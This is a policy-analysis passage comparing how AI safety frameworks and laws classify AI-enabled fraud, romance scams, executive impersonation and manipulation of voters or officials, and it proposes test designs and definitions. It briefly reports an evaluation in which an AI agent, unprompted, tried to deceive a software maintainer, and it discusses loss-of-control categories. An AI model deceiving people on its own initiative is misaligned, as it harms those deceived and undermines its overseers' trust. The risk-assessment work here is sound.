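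OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with the Code. It copied the Code's descriptions of cyber offence and weapons almost word for word, but changed the description of manipulation much more. It kept "strategic distortion of human behavior", dropped the reference to beliefs, and replaced the targets and means with examples: influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

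All of these examples concern the public. The list isn't exhaustive, so fraud could still fit the opening phrase, but few readers would expect a result on romance scams there. OpenAI also dropped the reference to high-stakes decision-makers, so it is less clear whether the category includes an attempt to manipulate one powerful person in private.

Google describes harmful manipulation as the misuse of models with high manipulative capabilities in ways that could reasonably result in "large scale harm", without specifying a target. Google's threshold requires changes in beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", and a decision about someone's life savings could be one of these. But the changes must also happen "over the course of interactions with the model". The victim of a scam compound may be talking to a worker who pastes in replies from ChatGPT, and it is debatable whether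 that counts as interacting with the model. The same problem arises when a propagandist posts a model's articles under false names.

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, has no category for manipulation. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, the law requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic" risks. These include a model engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", or lying to an owner to get them to hand over property willingly. A California State Assembly legislative analysis has the same wording.

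An AI-run romance-baiting scam could therefore fall within California's definition, but the condition about human oversight would exclude the same scam if a criminal closely supervised the model. The criminal would still be guilty of fraud, but the developer would not have to assess the risk as a catastrophic one. The condition makes sense for models that act out of control, but it excludes fraud as syndicates currently run it.

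OpenAI's framework has a similar list of crimes under loss of control, but without the words "false pretense". OpenAI also wrote its framework to comply with California's law, so "theft" presumably has the same meaning in both. If so, fraud by an autonomous model comes under loss of control, while fraud by a criminal using a model might come under manipulation or not be included.

### How two reference works divide them

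The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the two hazards. It discusses fraud, along with blackmail and sexual deepfakes, under criminal uses of AI-generated content, and discusses influence and manipulation separately.

This grouping suits executive impersonation, because the deception relies heavily on fake faces and voices. In one study that the report cites, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The grouping suits romance-baiting less well, because most of the messages would be harmless if a real friend had sent them.

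The grouping also affects which safeguards seem relevant. For fake content, the report discusses watermarks and warning labels. In one study, labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. Better labels might help an employee who receives a fake video of a manager, but they would be less help to someone like Jean Booth, who stayed attached to a scammer even after she had begun to realise he wasn't real.

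The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* places both hazards under malicious actors but separates them into the subheadings "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" and "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists 193 incidents under the fraud heading and 84 under the influence heading.

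Those counts don't show that fraud is the greater danger. Influence operations are harder to notice, and the counts don't measure how much harm each incident caused.

Both works distinguish fraud from mass influence, but they use "manipulation" differently. The *International AI Safety Report* groups manipulation with influence, whereas the MIT repository groups targeted manipulation with fraud. Two developers could therefore both separate fraud from influence and still put the same case under different headings.

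### Six cases

The table applies the four definitions to six cases. It leaves out how large the harm must be, because the threshold of $1 billion in a single incident would exclude most fraud from California's law, whatever the method. "Another category" means that the same framework covers the case under cyber offence or loss of control.

| Case | EU Code | OpenAI | Google | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
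| Criminals use a model to run a romance scam | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded |
| A fraudster fakes a payment order with a prerecorded video of an executive | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded |
| Chatbots pose as local voters in a covert election campaign | Covered | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| A foreign state uses a chatbot to manipulate a minister in private | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Excluded |
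| An AI agent deceives a software maintainer on its own initiative | Covered in another category | Covered in another category | Unclear | Covered |
| Many AI personas befriend voters for months to change their votes | Covered | Covered | Covered | Excluded |

All three definitions of manipulation include the covert election campaign, but none clearly includes either kind of fraud. A developer's manipulation category therefore probably covers influence on the public, and fraud only if the developer reads the wording broadly.

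Whether a manipulation category covers executive impersonation depends on the details of the case. Google's threshold excludes the prerecorded video because nobody interacts with a model. If an AI system had phoned the Arup employee and answered his questions, the case would have been unclear. The EU definition might apply if being able to send $25.6 million on his own authorisation made him a high-stakes decision-maker. But the Commission's examples of harm concern democracy and fundamental rights, so it probably had political or military leaders in mind. If the fraudster had asked for a password instead of a payment and used it to break into the company's systems, the case would also have involved cyber offence.

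The minister's case combines features of both hazards. As in fraud, the attacker needs only one person to yield and can spend a lot on the attempt. As in mass persuasion, the harm falls on the public, and there may be no victim who complains. Political experiments would reveal little about this threat, because an average shift of five points among thousands of voters doesn't show whether one experienced politician would change a decision. Payment checks wouldn't help either. A government would do better to require officials to record who has advised them and to get a second opinion on important decisions.

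In tests that AISI disclosed in August 2026, an agent tried to deceive a software maintainer. This case differs from all the others because no attacker instructed the agent to deceive anyone. Google defines misuse as people using a model's dangerous capabilities, so its manipulation category does not include an agent acting on its own. Google also has a warning level for models that can avoid human oversight, but deceiving an outsider is not quite the same as avoiding oversight.

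Propensity is essential in assessing such agents, though it is of little use in assessing ordinary fraud. The safeguards also differ, since a developer can limit what an agent is allowed to do and require a person to approve its messages. Loss of control is therefore a sensible main category for this case, although a fraud test could show how successful the agent's deception would be.

The personas that befriend voters use the methods of a romance-baiting scam for the purposes of an election campaign. The Chinese dating app's Claude personas chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, which suggests how many voters such an operation could reach. If it gained the votes of 5% of that many people, an invented rate, it would have 1,250 extra votes, enough to have changed the result in Florida in 2000.

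In an electorate of one million, however, 1,250 votes are only about an eighth of a percentage point. To move the vote by half a point, the operation would need 5,000 votes, so it would have to befriend 100,000 people, a tenth of the electorate. This is difficult, but the personas would have an advantage over the chatbots in political experiments because they could keep talking to voters until polling day. Much of the chatbots' effect faded within a month.

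Neither of the usual tests would measure this threat properly. A nine-minute political conversation is too short to create a friendship, and a fraud trial that ends with a request to install an app doesn't measure votes. An assessor would need a long trial that measures political opinions at the end.

### Accurate persuasion

None of the six cases involves a campaign that openly uses a chatbot to give voters accurate arguments. Such a campaign could have a large effect, but it would probably fall outside all four definitions. The EU Code includes persuasion as a possible means of manipulation, but it requires a "distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, and honest argument isn't a distortion.

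Political experiments also count changes of opinion that result from sound arguments, which creates a problem for manipulation thresholds. If a model exceeded a threshold, its developer could argue that the result didn't count because most of the effect was rational persuasion. A developer should therefore decide before the test whether the threshold includes accurate persuasion.

An assessor who left accurate persuasion out of the test could miss much of a campaign's effect, because a company could instruct a popular chatbot to favour one candidate by selecting true facts. A developer that tests for accurate persuasion could still allow labelled campaign bots while preventing covert ones, but it would need to measure the total effect, including that of accurate messages, to judge how much damage a covert campaign could do.

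### One category with one threshold

The simplest option is to put both hazards under manipulation and set one threshold. A developer would run one set of tests and publish one result, and nobody would have to decide whether the personas that befriend voters belong with fraud or politics. A single category would also be the natural choice if the two hazards depended on the same ability. The EU Code's list of capabilities that can create systemic risks has a single entry for manipulating, persuading and deceiving.

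A test of one ability can miss many of the models that are best at another, even when the two abilities are closely related. Suppose a developer wants to identify the 10% of models that are best at fraud, but tests only political persuasion. Choosing 10% of the models at random would find about 10% of them. If the two abilities had a correlation of 0.25, the average that Dementaviciute and colleagues found between persuasion tests, the top 10% on the political test would include only about 19% of the models best at fraud. With a correlation of 0.8, it would include about 56%. These figures assume that both abilities follow a bell curve.

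Averaging the results of separate fraud and political persuasion tests can hide a dangerous model. If a model scores 90 out of 100 for fraud and 30 for political persuasion, its average is 60, so it would pass a threshold of 70 despite its high fraud score. The developer could instead add safeguards when either score exceeds 70, but it would then have two thresholds and still need to run both tests.

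A single result also gives a developer little help in choosing safeguards, because countering fraud involves working with banks, while countering mass persuasion involves checking popular chatbots for bias. Removing fake accounts helps against both but isn't enough for either.

The EU Code could make a poor choice of test more harmful. It allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe" to one that has already been assessed, which can reduce the work required. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant, quick benchmarks. If all the manipulation benchmarks concerned politics, a model specially trained for companionship might meet this condition even if it were much better at romance scams. The Code also requires no known differences that could materially increase the risk, but a developer that never tested for fraud might not know about this one.

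### Two categories

Separate categories for fraud and mass persuasion would make it obvious what a developer had tested. A reader looking for results on romance scams would look under fraud and easily notice if there were none. Each category could also have its own specialists, since scam investigators need contacts at banks and dating sites, while people who investigate influence operations need contacts at social media companies and electoral authorities.

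The tests would cost more, but the extra cost may be modest for a large developer. A fraud trial needs about 115 people in each of two groups if the model does much worse than skilled people. At 15 minutes a day for a week, that is:

230 people × 7 days × 15 minutes = about 400 hours

A political experiment that can detect a two-point effect needs about 880 people in each of two groups, assuming researchers also ask for opinions before the conversation. At nine minutes each, this comes to at most:

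1,760 people × 9 minutes = about 260 hours

A developer that already runs the political experiment would therefore need about 400 more hours of participants' time for each model. It would also need to pay skilled people to conduct about 200 hours of fraud conversations, arrange an ethics review and support participants who become distressed. The trial needn't delay a release much, because the political experiment already requires a follow-up weeks later. Adding executive impersonation or testing several languages would increase the cost.

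The boundary between the categories is a bigger problem. The MIT repository's heading for targeted manipulation suggests that manipulating the minister belongs with fraud, whereas the EU definition groups high-stakes decision-makers with large populations. If one developer followed the MIT repository and another followed the EU definition, their results for "fraud" and "influence" would not be comparable.

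Two separate teams could also both miss the personas that befriend voters. The election team might test only short political conversations, and the fraud team might test long friendships only for financial loss. Developers with two categories would need a rule that sends any case with features of both to both teams. Those that follow the EU Code would still have to report on harmful manipulation, so they would need to explain how their two categories fit under that heading.

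### One category with two thresholds

A developer could keep manipulation as a single category but give each hazard its own threat model, test and threshold. Google already uses this structure for AI research. Under one heading, it sets one threshold for models that greatly speed up AI development and another, with stronger recommended security, for models that can fully automate it.

This would let a developer do the shared work once. Both tests require a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and both benefit from checking whether it can keep up an invented identity. The same team could also combine parts of the two tests in the cases of the minister and the personas that befriend voters. The developer could report both results under the EU's existing heading, without waiting for regulators to create a new category.

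A single category could lead a developer to neglect the harder test in favor of the easier one. OpenAI's weapons category includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and says it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings. It gives good reasons for this, including the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. For manipulation, a developer might similarly concentrate on politics because fraud trials take longer and raise more ethical problems. But romance scams don't require rare material, so failing to test for them would be harder to justify.

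A shared heading could also make incomplete testing less obvious. A developer that had tested only political persuasion could announce that its model was below the threshold for manipulation. To prevent this, developers should name the hazard each result covers, mark missing tests as "not tested", and not publish a combined score.

### Moving fraud elsewhere

Another option is to treat fraud as cyber offence or ordinary crime and keep only mass persuasion in the manipulation category. Banks, police forces and consumer agencies already deal with fraud, while frontier safety frameworks address harm on a scale that a single fraud rarely reaches. Removing fraud would also leave the category with a single unit of measurement. The *International AI Safety Report* partly supports this division, since it treats fraud as a criminal use of AI.

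It would work fairly well for executive impersonation. A fraudster often wants a password, and companies' security teams already train employees to recognise phishing. Payment checks may also prevent more of this fraud than any restriction on a model.

Moving fraud into the cyber offence category would not by itself add a suitable test for romance-baiting. The EU Code defines cyber offence in terms of large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and its examples include finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI's tiers for cyber offence have a similar focus. A model could be bad at all of these tasks and still keep a lonely person attached for months. A developer would have to add a week-long fraud trial to its cyber tests, so this option would save little money.

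Leaving fraud to the police would save money, but it would remove the need for any test before release. The *International AI Safety Report* finds little systematic data on how often AI-enabled crimes happen or how severe they are, partly because embarrassed victims and companies don't report them. Police might therefore not notice an increase until long after a model's release, when it would be too late to take back a downloadable one.

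This option would also need to cover the minister's case, because privately manipulating one official is not mass persuasion and may involve no crime. A developer that kept only mass persuasion could end up with no test for such manipulation unless it named powerful individuals as a separate target, as the Commission did.

### Choosing between the options

| Option | Does one test result decide both? | Can one safeguard plan serve both? | What it may leave out | Cost | Can readers compare developers? |
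| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One category, one threshold | Yes, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it | No | The hazard that the chosen test doesn't measure | Lowest | Only if all developers use the same test |
| Two categories | No | No, but each category can have its own plan | Cases that combine features of both | Two tests and two sets of rules | Yes, if developers draw the boundary in the same place |
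| One category, two thresholds | No | No, but each threshold can have its own plan | Little, if the definition names both hazards | Two tests and one set of rules | Yes, if developers publish both results |
| Fraud moved elsewhere | No, it decides only mass persuasion | No | Romance-baiting, and possibly the minister | Low, unless the new category adds a fraud trial | For persuasion, but probably not for fraud |

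One category with two thresholds is the best of these options, mainly because it fits the existing EU category and has people who understand both hazards assess the mixed cases. Its advantage over two categories is small, since a developer with good fraud and election teams could do just as well with two categories if it assigned mixed cases to both. A single threshold is much worse than either, because a developer could pass its test without learning anything reliable about one of the hazards.

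None of the options would do much about small or old models. California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A scammer can use a less advanced model from another developer, so governments would need payment checks and rules for dating sites however developers arranged their categories.

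### A definition that includes both

A shared category needs a definition that doesn't leave fraud to the reader's interpretation. For example, it could include the risk that people or AI agents will use a model to:

- deceive or manipulate chosen individuals into giving up money or access, or making a particular decision
- shift the beliefs or behaviour of a large population, whether with true or false claims

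Romance scams, executive impersonation and the deception of the software maintainer would come under the first point. So would the minister's case, even though the public would suffer the harm. The covert election campaign would come under the second point, and the personas that befriend voters would come under both.

This definition includes some ordinary political campaigning, so it would be far too broad to use as a ban. It would work for choosing what to test, because the thresholds would determine when a developer had to add safeguards.

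For the mixed cases, an assessor can base the type of conversation on the attacker's method and the measurement on the harm. To test the personas, researchers could have a model befriend volunteers for several weeks and bring up politics only towards the end. A control group would spend as long talking to a friendly model that never argued for a candidate. The difference in political opinions between the groups would measure how much the model had changed people's minds, and a follow-up could test whether the friendship made the change last longer.

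Researchers are unlikely to recruit serving ministers, but they could ask former officials to make a realistic policy decision after several conversations with a model. A professional lobbyist would argue for the same policy to a second group, since a foreign state could hire a lobbyist instead of using a model. Because so few former officials are available, the trial might detect only a very large difference between the groups. An assessor should treat the trial as a source of warning signs and not as proof that a model is safe.

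Developers could agree on shared scenarios even if they kept different headings. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a European Commission taskforce of companies that signed the Code of Practice has discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. The companies could begin with one romance scam and one election campaign, and agree on the length of contact, the comparison group and how to count refusals. A regulator could then compare two models on the same scam, even if one developer reported the result under manipulation and the other under fraud.
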